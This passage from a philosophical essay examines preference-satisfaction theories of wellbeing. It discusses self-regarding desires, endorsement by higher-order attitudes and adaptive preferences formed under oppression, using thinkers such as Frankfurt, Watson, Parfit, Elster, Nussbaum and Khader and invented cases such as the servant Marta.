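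How we describe a desire can also make a large difference. If Irena doesn't mind who pays for the clinic abroad, Parfit's theory excludes her desire that it stay open, as in the earlier table. If she wants to be the person who kept it open, the desire counts. When the information and endorsement conditions also apply, counting it changes her score for staying from +2 to −1 and her score for moving from −2 to +1. Whether she should leave home therefore depends on exactly what she wants for the clinic, which she may never have considered.

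### Whether the restriction is circular

The examples of the fan and the parent suggest that the relevant distinction may not be between desires about oneself and desires about other things. Counting only self-interested desires instead would be a problem, because the theory is supposed to explain what a person's interest is. Schwartz writes that an analysis in terms of strictly self-interested preferences would be "circular or nearly so". His own rough definition of self-regarding preferences excludes those based on an ultimate aim of promoting someone else's welfare, goals or happiness, so we must already know what welfare is to apply it. Sidgwick's phrase "for himself" has the same problem if it means "for his own good". It then excludes the self-loathing man, but only by assuming what the theory was meant to explain.

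Barrett tries to keep this kind of restriction without the circle. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds a fourth element, its target, meaning the person for whose sake one has it. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. The desires can have the same object and the same strength, yet she could reasonably resent one of them. Barrett then proposes that

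x is good for A to the extent that A desires x for A's own sake.

This proposal handles most of the cases well. You want the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery does not benefit you. In Pig Slice, you act for your friend's sake, or because it is right, so your craving is the only desire that counts. Loving parents want their children to flourish both for the children's sake and for their own, which explains how the parents can benefit too. The proposal may even help with the self-loathing man, since his desire to be badly off is presumably not for his own sake.

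Barrett argues that his definition of welfare is not circular, against the suspicion that wanting something for someone's sake just means wanting it because it is good for them. Whose sake a desire is for, he says, is a psychological fact, not a fact about what benefits anyone. I can want something for your sake that you don't want for your own, and on his theory it would then do you no good. He adds that even if such desires always involved the thought that the thing was good for the person, the definition would refer only to people's thoughts about welfare. Similarly, the view that an act is wrong if most people believe it is wrong may have other faults, but it isn't circular.

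He also denies that such desires always involve that thought. A mother may tell her adult son, who is prosperous and debauched, that she wants him to be a good person for his sake, even if it makes him worse off. The example separates acting for someone's sake from promoting their welfare, but it creates a difficulty for Barrett's proposal. The son might come to agree with his mother, and want to be virtuous for his own sake while expecting to be worse off. Barrett's definition implies that becoming virtuous would benefit him in that respect, which Barrett accepts, comparing it to achieving any other personal project. But if the mother can want virtue for her son's sake without taking it to be part of his welfare, it is unclear why it should become part of his welfare when he wants it for his own sake.

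### Why economists need the distinction

Economists who rank policies often use a social welfare function, a rule that turns facts about everyone's wellbeing into an overall ranking. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, identifies two assumptions behind this method. The first is that an outcome is morally better if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The second is that someone is at least as well off with x as with y if and only if she would prefer x to y, or be indifferent between them, "under conditions of rationality, good information and self-interest". Without the self-interest condition, the method would treat a person's moral commitments as facts about what benefits her.

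Schwartz's example shows the damage this could do. Suppose a health service can treat either the father or the daughter, and both prefer that it treat her. If all their preferences count, treating her makes both of them better off, so the service has no conflicting interests to weigh. If only self-interested preferences count, each would be better off as the patient, so treating her benefits her and harms him. The service may still decide to treat her, but it should recognise the father's loss, especially if it gives priority to the worst off when deciding whom to help next. Without the restriction, the more generous people are, the better off they appear when others receive what they have given up.

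The father's preference is left out here only because satisfying it does not benefit him. Hausman and McPherson likewise treat preferences as good evidence of welfare only where people are choosing in their own interest. Goodin's officials, by contrast, ignore some preferences about other people out of respect for those people.

Adler does not say how to identify self-interested preferences, and his argument does not depend on how this is done. But his second assumption uses self-interest to define wellbeing, so Schwartz's circularity objection applies to that assumption unless something like Barrett's proposal succeeds.

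On some theories, moral facts depend on what a group of idealised advisers would prefer, and Adler requires those preferences to be impartial, not self-interested. A voting rule can count what voters want whether they are thinking of themselves or of justice. The father wants his daughter treated because she is his daughter, and that preference is neither self-interested nor impartial. It would therefore count in a vote, but not in measuring his wellbeing or judging what is morally best.

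## Counting only preferences the person endorses

A drug addict's craving can pass both the information condition and the self-regarding condition, because he may know everything about the drug and the craving is about his own life. But if he hates having the craving, it is hard to believe that he gains anything by satisfying it. The endorsement condition excludes cravings like his, because it counts a preference only if the person approves of having it.

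A preference can be either endorsed or informed without being both. Irena is glad to be someone who cares about her grandmother's house, but her wish to live there is uninformed because she doesn't know about the mould. With the slot machines, we can suppose she knows the odds and remembers every miserable morning after. No further fact would change her desire to play, but she still wishes she did not have it.

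### Five accounts of endorsement

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) tries to explain what makes someone a person and what free will is. He starts from the fact that people have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have other desires. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew how the craving felt. The doctor wants to crave the drug, but he doesn't want to take it or to satisfy the craving if he acquires it. His second-order desire is therefore not what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which is a second-order desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

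Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. On his view, to value a thing is to desire to desire it. This seems to imply that the doctor values the drug, since he wants to crave it. A defender could reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means of helping his patients, and that to value something is to want to desire it for its own sake.

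Watson (1975) argues in *Free Agency* that to value something is to think it good or worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees no value in doing so. More often, people see some value in what they want but want it more strongly than they think it deserves. Watson identifies a person's values with the ends and principles that the person would, in a calm and honest moment, say define a good life.

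Parfit takes a similar approach by counting global preferences, which are about life as a whole. Since people take their passing desires into account when they form a global preference, he thinks we can ignore those desires afterwards.

L. W. Sumner moves further from the preference satisfaction theory. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that a person is well off when she is satisfied with her life and her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Roughly, her satisfaction must not depend on ignorance of her circumstances, and it must reflect her own values rather than ones others instilled through manipulation or indoctrination. On his view, being satisfied with one's life in this way is itself the benefit, so he does not use endorsement to select which desires count.

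### Addictions, pains and radios

Parfit imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is painless as long as you satisfy it within an hour, the injection gives no pleasure, and you will never run out. You would rather not become addicted, and afterwards you will always regret it, but only mildly, since the main cost is having to carry supplies around. Suppose that the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your wish to be cured has a strength of 4 each day. The addiction then changes your total by

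10 − 4 = +6 a day, or +2,190 a year.

Parfit finds it implausible that the addiction makes your life better. If only global preferences count, the addiction makes your life worse, because you would prefer a life without it both before and after the first injection.

Parfit also compares fifty superb years with a very long life that is barely worth living. If each superb year is worth 1,000 and each year of the long life is worth 1, the long life has the higher total once it lasts more than 50,000 years. Parfit thinks the superb life is better, and he expects he would globally prefer it whichever life he had.

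A simpler way to deal with the addiction is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit shows that this fails for pain. Someone in great pain intensely wants not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, because the state would not be painful if he didn't mind it. Ignoring the desire would imply, absurdly, that the pain is not bad for him.

Frankfurt's notion of a volition seems to avoid this result. A patient with a headache may wish he had no desire for relief, but given that he has this desire, he wants it to move him to take an aspirin. Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always gives in. He wants his desire to refrain to move him instead. But a prisoner under torture may be determined not to let his desire for relief move him to betray his friends, and his pain is surely still bad for him. Watson's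 account handles this case better, since the prisoner can value relief while valuing loyalty more.

Warren Quinn imagines a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. Quinn could not see how this state would give the man any reason to do so. Heathwood adds that if it gives him no reason, turning on radios does him no good either. Unlike the unwilling addict, this man may never have thought about his habit. If we exclude only the desires that people disapprove of, his desire still counts, so a theorist who wants to exclude it must require positive approval. On Frankfurt's account even that may not be enough, because people can form second-order volitions on any basis. The man could decide on a whim that he wants his urge to move him, and his desire would then count. On Watson's account, it would count only if he thought that turning on radios was worth doing.

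Heathwood rejects the endorsement condition and explains these cases by whether the person is genuinely attracted to the prospect. The man with the radios acts from habit, without enthusiasm, and Heathwood suspects the same is true of Parfit's addict. If the injection did appeal to the addict each morning, Heathwood would accept that it benefits him, even though he wishes he were not addicted. Heathwood points out that the case has none of the usual signs of addiction, such as rising doses, illness or neglected responsibilities, and compares it to introducing someone to a new food or hobby that they come to love.

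The comparison is convincing for a harmless drug that someone enjoys. In real addictions, much of the harm to the addict is damage to his health, work and family, and he has desires about those too. Adding up all his desires may therefore give the right answer without an endorsement condition. The choice between the two approaches could decide where Irena should live. If the slot machines genuinely appeal to her, Heathwood would count her desire to play them, and leaving out that desire changed the verdict from the city back to the village.

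### Being ashamed of a harmless pleasure

Suppose Owen's parents taught him that dancing is wicked. He loves to dance alone in his kitchen, where it harms nobody, but he is ashamed of it and wishes he didn't want to. It seems better for him to lose the shame than the dancing. Yet his desire to dance fails most tests of endorsement. He doesn't want the desire to move him, he doesn't want to have it, and he would prefer a life without it.

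On Watson's account, the answer depends on what Owen thinks when he considers dancing calmly. Watson argues that people can absorb an attitude from their upbringing, express it in moral language and feel guilty when they go against it, without valuing what it favours. If Owen sees nothing wrong with dancing and his shame is only a habit, he values dancing, and his desire to dance counts as endorsed.

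But Owen may believe what his parents taught him. Watson contrasts a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil with a celibate who sees some value in sex but more in abstinence. Only the celibate thinks he is giving something up. If people benefit only from what they value, the first man is right that he loses nothing, and so is Owen if he thinks he would lose nothing by never dancing again. The endorsement condition is too strong here, because it lets bad teaching determine what is good for Owen.

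A theorist could also impose conditions on the endorsement. Perhaps Owen would stop being ashamed under Lewis's ideal conditions, so dancing could be a value even though he does not value it now. But the theorist must then say which conditions are ideal, and the objections to idealisation apply again. Sumner's requirement of autonomy would disqualify shame that came from indoctrination. But people usually learn to be ashamed of cruelty from their parents too, and few people think this discredits the shame. The theorist needs a way to tell indoctrination from ordinary moral education without assuming that cruelty is bad and dancing is harmless.

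The table shows how each account treats the four cases.

| What endorsement consists in | Painless addiction | Turning on radios | Unwilling addict | Owen's dancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting the desire to move one to act | Excluded | Excluded, unless he forms such a wish | Excluded | Excluded |
| Desiring to desire the thing | Excluded | Excluded, unless he wants the urge for its own sake | Excluded | Excluded |
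| Judging the thing good or worth doing | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Counts if the shame is only a habit |
| Having a global preference for a life that includes it | Excluded | Excluded, unless he wants such a life | Excluded | Excluded |
| Informed and autonomous satisfaction with one's life | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit | Depends on whether the shame is autonomous |

### Why some attitudes should have authority over others

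Hollis's objection to Goodin was about weak wishes to be rid of strong desires. Watson raises a more general form of it. Second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. If Owen wants to dance and also wants not to be moved by that desire, we need a reason to side with the second-order desire. A third-order desire in its favour would need support from a fourth, and so on without end.

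Frankfurt anticipated this regress and thought that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of his desires. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can properly insist that no question about still higher desires arises. Watson replies that simply refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. If decisive commitment gives a desire its authority, the orders of desire seem unnecessary, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. He thinks they usually do this, by asking what is worth doing. Someone who decides that his work is worth doing will therefore also want his desire to work to prevail.

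*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the same question about Watson's account, arguing that unless people can give persuasive reasons for their values, he has only moved the regress from desires to values. Watson's account partly answers this. People can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of their other values, and someone who rejected all of them at once would have no standpoint left. This explains why people must rely on some of their values when deciding what to do, but it doesn't show that what they value is good for them. Owen's case suggests that it may not be.

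Defenders of endorsement might appeal instead to Railton's idea that a person's good should not be alien to him, since the unwilling addict experiences his craving as an alien force. But Heathwood points out that Railton wrote of what a person finds attractive and engaging. A craving may engage an addict far more than his considered values do, and someone with depression may judge friendship worthwhile without feeling drawn to it. Railton's idea therefore gives some support both to counting what a person judges good and to counting what attracts him, so defenders of endorsement need a further reason to put judgement first.

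### Children, animals and people who do not reflect

Frankfurt calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". His wantons include very young children, all non-human animals with desires, and perhaps some adults. Watson says that animals, as we normally think of them, have no system of values. If only endorsed preferences counted, feeding a hungry baby or dog wouldn't benefit it, but it plainly does. Oxford University Press' *Gary Watson*, a set of study questions, mentions a related worry that Watson's account of free agency demands too much of children and of people with Alzheimer's disease.

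A defender could count every desire that the individual does not disown. This gives the right answer for babies and dogs, but it also means again counting the desire of the man who turns on radios. A defender could instead count what the individual would endorse if the question came up. This works well for adults who seldom reflect. Frankfurt notes that some people want to be kind and are, without forethought or struggle, so endorsement need not involve deliberation. But this test works badly for babies, because a baby able to consider the question would be a very different creature, with different desires.

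The defender might instead restrict the condition to those who can endorse their desires, and use another theory for everyone else. But earache seems bad for a baby and an adult in much the same way, so it would be odd to need two explanations. Children also acquire the capacity gradually, so no particular age seems a sensible point to change theories.

Dementia adds a further difficulty. Suppose a retired professor despised television quiz shows all her life and hoped she would never come to like them. She now has Alzheimer's disease and watches them with delight. She disowned the preference before she had it, and she may now be unable to endorse or disown it. It seems harsh to say that the programmes do her no good because of an opinion she no longer holds.

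### When people change which preferences they want

Healthy people also change their minds about which preferences they want to have. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that this counts against preference satisfaction theories in general. He thinks caring about one's own preferences is central to human life. A committed campaigner against poverty wants to keep caring about it, and a good friend takes steps to maintain the friendship. A person's limited preferences rank circumstances with their preferences held fixed, while their extended preferences rank combinations of circumstances and preferences. Voorhoeve concludes that a satisfaction theory should use extended preferences, because only these reflect people's concern about which preferences they have.

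He then imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, come to care about banking and do well at it. Voorhoeve measures satisfaction on a scale from 0, for the worst combination Paul can imagine, to 1, for the best. With his present preferences, Paul puts remaining a struggling artist at 0.8. This means that he would be indifferent between that life and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best combination and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. Writing v(A) for the value he assigns with an artist's preferences and v(B) for the value he would assign with a banker's,

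v(A) of being a struggling artist with an artist's preferences = 0.8

v(A) of being a successful banker with a banker's preferences = 0.3

v(B) of being a successful banker with a banker's preferences = 1.

If we score each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, as Parfit does when he compares the party with *King Lear*, banking scores 1 and art scores 0.8. Voorhoeve objects that this ignores Paul's interest in remaining someone who cares about art. If we use his present preferences for both lives, art scores 0.8 and banking scores 0.3. But if Paul becomes a banker and is glad of it, we would be judging his life by values he has given up.

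One compromise is to weight each set of a person's preferences by how long they hold it. Suppose Paul has an artist's preferences for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. The weighted average would imply that evening classes in art appreciation would do the banker good, even though he sees no value in them.

Ordinary changes of taste do not raise this problem. If a woman cares only about pleasure and her favourite food changes from fish to steak, her extended preferences stay the same, so we can judge both dinners by the pleasure they would give her at the time.

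One reply is that Paul prefers the life of an artist because he thinks art matters, not because he thinks that life would be better for him. He might then be like someone who makes a sacrifice for an ideal. Voorhoeve rules this out by counting only self-regarding preferences, but he also suggests that Paul believes a life devoted to art is superior, which sounds like an ideal. The comparison of 1 with 0.8 is also questionable, because it assumes that the best life by an artist's standards and the best life by a banker's are equally good for Paul. A theorist who adds up desires by their strength need not accept that assumption, but she must still decide which of Paul's desires to use.

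She could also accept that preferences do not always rank such lives. If Paul would prefer the artist's life with both sets of preferences, it is better for him, and if the two sets conflict, neither life is better for him. This avoids overruling either version of Paul, but it gives him no answer about which school to choose.

For public purposes, Voorhoeve would measure welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise. The list would include health, leisure and developing one's abilities, along with the conditions that help people keep or develop the values they want. He accepts that the list will not weigh these goods exactly as each person does, but argues that no measure based on preferences can fully respect each person's view either.

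Voorhoeve assumes throughout that coercion, oppression and unduly narrow options played no part in changing Paul's preferences. If art schools had rejected Paul because of his background, and he had come to love banking only afterwards, his satisfaction as a banker would be weaker evidence that the change was good for him.

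## Preferences formed under oppression or deprivation

A person can have a well-informed preference about their own life, and fully approve of it, yet have it only because nothing better was ever open to them. The last of the four conditions excludes such preferences. It excluded Irena's desire for her brothers to manage her money, which changed the verdict from the village to the city.

Discussions of these preferences usually start with the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called this adaptive preference formation and argued that it is a problem for utilitarians, who would see no loss in keeping grapes from a fox who thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he expects never to get them.

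Suppose a farmer can give some grapes to a fox, who wants them with a strength of 10, or to a bird, who wants them with a strength of 4. The fox should get them. But this farmer has always favoured birds, so the fox has talked himself out of wanting grapes. The farmer now compares 4 with 0 and gives the grapes to the bird, using the fox's indifference to justify the policy that caused it.

### Adapting unawares and adapting on purpose

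People also adjust their wants deliberately, and Elster did not object to that. He called it character planning, and his main example was the Stoic who trains himself to want only what he can have. The fox, by contrast, does not notice his preferences changing. Unconscious changes like his also tend to go further than necessary and to make people disparage what is out of reach, whereas a planner would learn to appreciate what is available.

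In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) considers and rejects three ways of making this contrast precise. The first is that adaptation is a causal process, but deliberate planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is getting hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks that hunger undermines autonomy. The third is that a planner's higher-order preferences shape his lower-order ones, while mere drives shape the fox's. Colburn rejects this using Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to obey her husband. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she wants to have only obedient desires, so she unconsciously suppresses her reluctance. Her higher-order preference shapes her lower-order one, yet she resembles the fox more than the Stoic.

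Colburn's own answer is that adaptation involves covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains a preference only while the person is unaware of it. If the fox realised that his only reason for calling the grapes sour was that he couldn't reach them, he could not go on believing they were sour on that basis. He would have to find another reason to avoid them or admit that he wanted them. For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and he thinks someone whose commitments have covert explanations has not decided for herself. Hunger does not have a covert explanation in this sense, since people can know why they are hungry and stay hungry.

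The Stoic also meets Colburn's requirement of freedom from covert influence, but so might a slave who knows he will never be free and sets out to get rid of his desire for freedom. David Zimmerman raised this worry about Elster's view, and called what the slave does self-abnegation. Colburn can say that autonomy has other requirements, and that the slave may fail one of them. But then we need to know what that requirement is, and it probably refers to how few options the slave had.

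### What deprived people have stopped wanting

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum brought the problem into debates about development. In the 1980s Sen wrote about landless labourers, exhausted porters and dominated housewives who learn to take pleasure in small things because they cannot bear to grieve all the time. He argued that measuring their wellbeing by their happiness or desires underestimates their deprivation. He cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta in which widows were much less likely than widowers to describe their health as poor. Sen attributed this to what widows had learned to expect.

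The survey is good evidence against relying on what people report, but weaker evidence against the preference satisfaction theory. On that theory, a desire is satisfied when the person gets what she wants, whether or not she feels satisfied. If a widow wants to be healthy and wrongly thinks she is, her desire is unsatisfied, whatever she tells the interviewer.

Nussbaum's cases come from India too. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband and thought the abuse was painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln and did not protest that women there did heavier work than men for less pay, with no chance of promotion. In a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without clean water apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Nussbaum concluded that governments should judge how people are doing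 by a list of central capabilities, such as being able to be healthy and hold property, and not by what people have come to want.

These women may not all have changed their preferences. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes five things that can happen to someone who cannot get what she wants. We can apply them to an invented servant, Marta, who went to work in a large house at twelve because girls in her district could do nothing else. Her employers never let her learn to read.

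| Change | Marta's attitude to reading at sixty | Does she still want to read? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disapproval | She would love to, but believes it is wrong for a servant | Yes |
| Resignation | She would love to, but thinks that her wishes do not matter | Yes |
| Hellenistic adaptation | Wanting it made her unhappy, so she let the wish go | No |
| Sour grapes | She has decided that books are dull | No |
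| Hostile habit | She sneers at books whenever she sees one, but would take a reading lesson at once if someone offered | Yes |

In three of the five cases Marta still has her old desire, so a theory that counts all her desires already counts its frustration as bad for her, without having to exclude any. Jayamma's silence may have been resignation of this kind. In another case Marta has decided that books are dull, which is a false belief about something she has never tried, and the information condition can deal with that. This leaves Hellenistic adaptation, which Breakey names after the Stoics and Epicureans and thinks is usually a good idea. People who go on wanting what they can't have are often disappointed and anxious, and waste effort that could have gone into something else. Nussbaum herself accepts that adults are better off for having given up a childhood wish to fly.

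Wise and unjust adaptations can produce the same change in a sum of desires. Hana, a runner, has a desire of strength 8 to reach the Olympics. After years of missing the qualifying time, she gives this up and comes to want, with a strength of 5, to win club races. She wins them, so her total rises from −8 to +5, a gain of 13. Marta's desire to read also had a strength of 8. She gives it up, comes to want, with a strength of 5, a spotless kitchen, and keeps one, so she gains 13 too. If only these totals mattered, Marta's employers could have benefited her just as much by training her to want less.

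We can partly answer this by comparing whole lives, adding up the desires Marta would have had in each. If a life with schooling would have scored +250, and her life in service scores +60, then keeping her out of school left her 190 worse off, even though she no longer wants to read. A theory that counts every actual desire can therefore explain why she counts as deprived, but only because the life with schooling happens to score higher. A servant with many small, easily satisfied desires might score as high as a teacher with ambitious ones.

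### Desires that survive full information

Oppression can also give people new desires. Suppose Marta takes pride in anticipating her employers' wishes and thinks this is the proper life for someone like her. Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, calls such desires deformed. Her example is women's "slavish desires". She argues that the usual tests, which require full information and the absence of psychosis, do not exclude them.

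Marta may know exactly how other women live, what they earn and how they feel about it, and still want to serve. Her desire depends on how much she thinks she matters compared with her employers, not on a mistake about other women's lives. On Brandt's test, a desire that someone learned firmly enough in childhood even counts as rational. The self-regarding condition does not exclude Marta's desire, because it is about her own life. The endorsement condition does not exclude it either, because she approves of her devotion, just as the wife in Friedman's example approves of being obedient.

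Superson adds a requirement inspired by Kant. She argues that the features that make a desire deformed also make it irrational for someone who appreciates her equal worth to adopt it. If Marta saw that she was worth as much as the people she works for, she could not rationally want to spend her life deferring to them as her betters.

This identifies what is disturbing about Marta's desire better than another fact about wages would. It also allows people to defer for other reasons. A nun can vow obedience, and a junior surgeon can follow a senior one's orders, without either thinking she is worth less than anyone else. Irena's case would depend on why she wants her brothers to manage her money. Her desire fails if she thinks women shouldn't handle money, but it may pass if she finds accounts boring and would rather design bridges.

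But equal worth is a moral idea, and many people do not accept it. A preference satisfaction theorist who requires people to believe in it no longer relies only on what people want and on the facts. She could say that equal worth is a fact that a fully informed person would know, but she would then have to explain how learning a moral fact differs from acquiring a value. The requirement may also commit the conditional fallacy. Marta longs to hear from her employer that she matters, and hearing it does her good, but she might not care about hearing it if she were confident of her own worth.

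### A servant, a wheelchair user and a runner

There are three competing kinds of criterion for what is wrong with adaptive preferences: how the preference arose, whether the person is autonomous in having it, and whether acting on it is bad for her. A good criterion should distinguish Marta's case from Hana's. It should also give a sensible result for Joel, who has used a wheelchair since a car accident at nineteen. He now coaches wheelchair basketball, most of his friends play it, and he says he is glad of the life he has.

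Elster's criterion concerns how a preference originated, so it excludes Marta's if her wants shifted without her noticing. But Joel probably didn't plan to become glad of his life either, and Hana may only have noticed one spring that she no longer cared about the Olympics. Breakey points out that most adjustment falls between the fox and the Stoic. When people tell themselves to grow up, or burn an old lover's photographs, they are changing their wants at least partly deliberately. If the criterion depends on how deliberate the change was, winning a club race could be good for Hana but not for another runner who came to want the same thing less thoughtfully, which seems odd.

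Many disabled people report that they are glad to be as they are, and critics often set these reports aside as adaptive. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this assumes what it needs to prove. We would not discount someone's satisfaction with being gay, or with being a woman, just because she could not easily be otherwise and had made her peace with it. We discount a disabled person's satisfaction only if we already believe that disability makes a life worse, and disabled people's testimony is some of the best evidence on that question. Barnes herself thinks that disability makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off, although living in a society that treats disabled people badly may do so. Someone could reject this view and still accept her point about testimony.

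Colburn's criterion asks whether the person could keep her preference while knowing its true explanation. Joel can say that he would never have taken up the sport without his injury and that he still loves it. Hana knows that she was too slow. Marta's case is less clear. If she believes that serving is her natural place, and would stop believing it once she saw that she had had no choice, the influence was covert. If she can say "I had no choice, and I grew to like it", she meets the criterion.

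Natalie Stoljar thinks autonomy requires more than this. She discussed women who took risks with contraception partly because they had absorbed the idea that respectable women do not plan for sex. Many of them weighed the costs and benefits carefully, but Stoljar argued that their preferences were not autonomous because they rested on oppressive norms about how women should behave. She therefore holds that autonomy depends partly on the content of a preference, so Marta's devotion would not be autonomous even if she knew exactly where it came from. Her view also means we can't decide whether someone is autonomous until we have decided which norms are oppressive.

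Serene Khader looks mainly at whether a preference is bad for the person. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, arose in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and would probably change if the person scrutinised it and lived in better conditions. Hana flourishes, so her preference is not suspect, however it came about. Joel's is suspect only if we count being able to walk as part of basic flourishing, and Barnes's argument gives us reason not to assume that. Marta's is suspect if her work has ruined her health or kept her from learning to read.

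The table below uses each criterion to filter what counts toward a person's wellbeing, although Colburn and Khader designed theirs for other purposes.

| What disqualifies a preference | Marta's wish to serve | Joel's gladness | Hana's lower aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adapted behind the person's back | Excluded | Excluded, if he did not notice the change | Excluded, if she did not notice the change |
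| Its explanation is covert (Colburn) | Depends on whether it would survive her knowing why she has it | Counts | Counts |
| It rests on oppressive norms | Excluded | Counts | Counts |
| A person who appreciated her equal worth could not rationally adopt it (Superson) | Excluded, if she thinks herself inferior | Counts | Counts |
| It conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions and would probably change in better ones | Excluded, if service has harmed her and she would change her mind | Counts, unless flourishing requires walking | Counts |

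The criteria that most reliably separate Marta from the other two rely on a value, whether equality, freedom from oppression or flourishing. This is less of a problem for Khader than for a preference satisfaction theorist, because she wants to help development workers decide when to look harder at what people say they want. For that she can use a modest list of basic goods that people from many cultures accept. Terlazzo (2015), in *Adaptive preferences*, distinguishes accounts with this political aim from accounts of wellbeing. She thinks political accounts are often less fully worked out because of their practical role, and that they should borrow from accounts of wellbeing.

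### Endorsing a preference now

Donald Bruckner denies that a preference has to be formed in the right way to be rational. Most people love the food they grew up with, and would have loved other food if they had grown up elsewhere. By his test, which Breakey quotes, an adaptive preference is rational if the person who has it would still approve of it after thinking it over. So a preference she didn't acquire autonomously can still be rational if she could keep it autonomously.

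Joel and Hana pass this test easily. So does the person who likes her mother's cooking, whom a test requiring untainted origins would wrongly exclude. The fox fails because, if he examined his opinion of the grapes, he would find that he had no evidence for it.

A critic might object that some people want so little that they waste their lives. Suppose Hana had been talented enough to win medals but had given up competing at fifteen because she hated losing. She might still endorse that choice on reflection. Bruckner would accept her preference, and he resists the view that a person's talents determine what is worth wanting. This is consistent with thinking that a person's good depends on what she wants. Those who think Hana wasted her life rely on an idea of what a good life for her would contain.

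Marta's case is the more serious problem. She would judge her devotion by the ideas about servants and employers that she learned in the house, and those ideas support it. Owen's shame about dancing raised the same difficulty for the endorsement condition. Bruckner could require more demanding reflection, with vivid knowledge of the alternatives, but he recognises that full information brings the problems Sobel and Rosati described. He also recognises that some kinds of reflection are not enough, but leaves open which kinds are.

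### Making the best of a bad deal

Harriet Baber doubts that most of the supposed victims have deformed preferences at all. She thinks that they make rational choices among bad options, and that observers mistake the choice for a preference for deprivation. Jayamma's ranking may have been:

promotion > present job > no job.

If protesting would probably get a woman dismissed and almost certainly not get her promoted, she should keep quiet. Her silence is no sign that she has stopped wanting promotion. Vasanti's history fits this account well. She left her husband once her brothers were able to help her, and later got a loan from a women's organisation to pay them back.

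Baber's explanation has two advantages. It treats poor women as competent judges of their own situation. It also lets the preference satisfaction theory explain what is wrong with that situation, because poverty and discrimination frustrate these women's strong desires. For example, giving Jayamma a promotion would satisfy a preference she already has.

Whether the explanation applies depends on the facts about each person. We could find out by offering the better option without its former drawbacks. If Marta gladly accepts reading lessons held during working hours, with no risk to her job, she had been bargaining. Refusing might still be sensible, since learning to read at sixty is hard work. But if she refuses because she thinks reading is not for people like her, her desire is of the kind that worried Superson. Baber may be right about most of Nussbaum's cases and still be wrong about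 this one. The women in Andhra Pradesh may be a different case, because if they did not know that their food and water were making them ill, they needed information.

### Whether being adaptive is the problem

Dale Dorsey goes further, arguing that the whole category is a distraction, whichever of two ways we define it. If we define adaptive preferences by the way they respond to a person's options, then Hana's preference is adaptive, and so is an adult's contentment with not being able to fly, so being adaptive is not a defect. If we instead build a defect into the definition, such as a lack of autonomy or a conflict with flourishing, then that defect is what makes the preference bad, and it would be just as bad in a preference that had not adapted to anything.

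An heiress who can have whatever she likes but starves herself to look fashionable illustrates the second half of the dilemma. Her preference conflicts with flourishing at least as badly as Marta's does. If that conflict is a reason to exclude Marta's preference, it is also a reason to exclude the heiress's, and that reason does not depend on how narrow a person's options are.

This view seems right about what makes satisfying a preference good or bad for someone, and it still allows adaptation to count as evidence. When everyone in a group wants only what the group is allowed to have, we should suspect that some of them would want more if they could get it, just as unanimous praise for a dictator should make us suspect fear. A doctor who learns that a patient has never been offered the alternative treatment has a reason to describe it before relying on what the patient says. So knowing the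 history of a preference can help us decide when to check for a false belief, a suppressed desire or a sense of inferiority.

The launderers' fourth condition is therefore not really independent of the others. Requiring information is enough to exclude an adaptive preference that rests on a mistake, and requiring endorsement is enough to exclude one that the person disowns. To exclude the remaining adaptive preferences, theorists have to appeal to equal worth or to flourishing, which come from outside the person's preferences.

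### At twelve and at sixty

In a later article on wellbeing, *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo argued that one preference can be both good and bad for the same person, depending on the point in her life from which we judge it. She relies on transformative experiences of the kind L. A. Paul described. If such an experience makes a deep enough change in what a person cares about, getting what she now wants may be better for her than getting what she would otherwise have wanted. Judged from before the change, getting what she would otherwise have wanted would have been better.

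Suppose that Marta at twelve was eager to go to school and would have rated a life with schooling at 0.9 on Voorhoeve's scale and a life in service at 0.3. At sixty she rates her life in service at 0.9 and the life of a schoolteacher, which now seems lonely and strange to her, at 0.4. On Terlazzo's view, we can condemn her employers for seriously wronging her by harming her as a girl, and still hold that it is good for her now to keep running the kitchen she is proud of.

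The two standpoints are useful for different decisions. It is too late to send Marta to school at twelve, so anyone who wants to help her now should mostly consider what is good for her at sixty. The earlier standpoint helps in deciding whether her employers owe her an apology or compensation, and whether other girls in the district should go to school.

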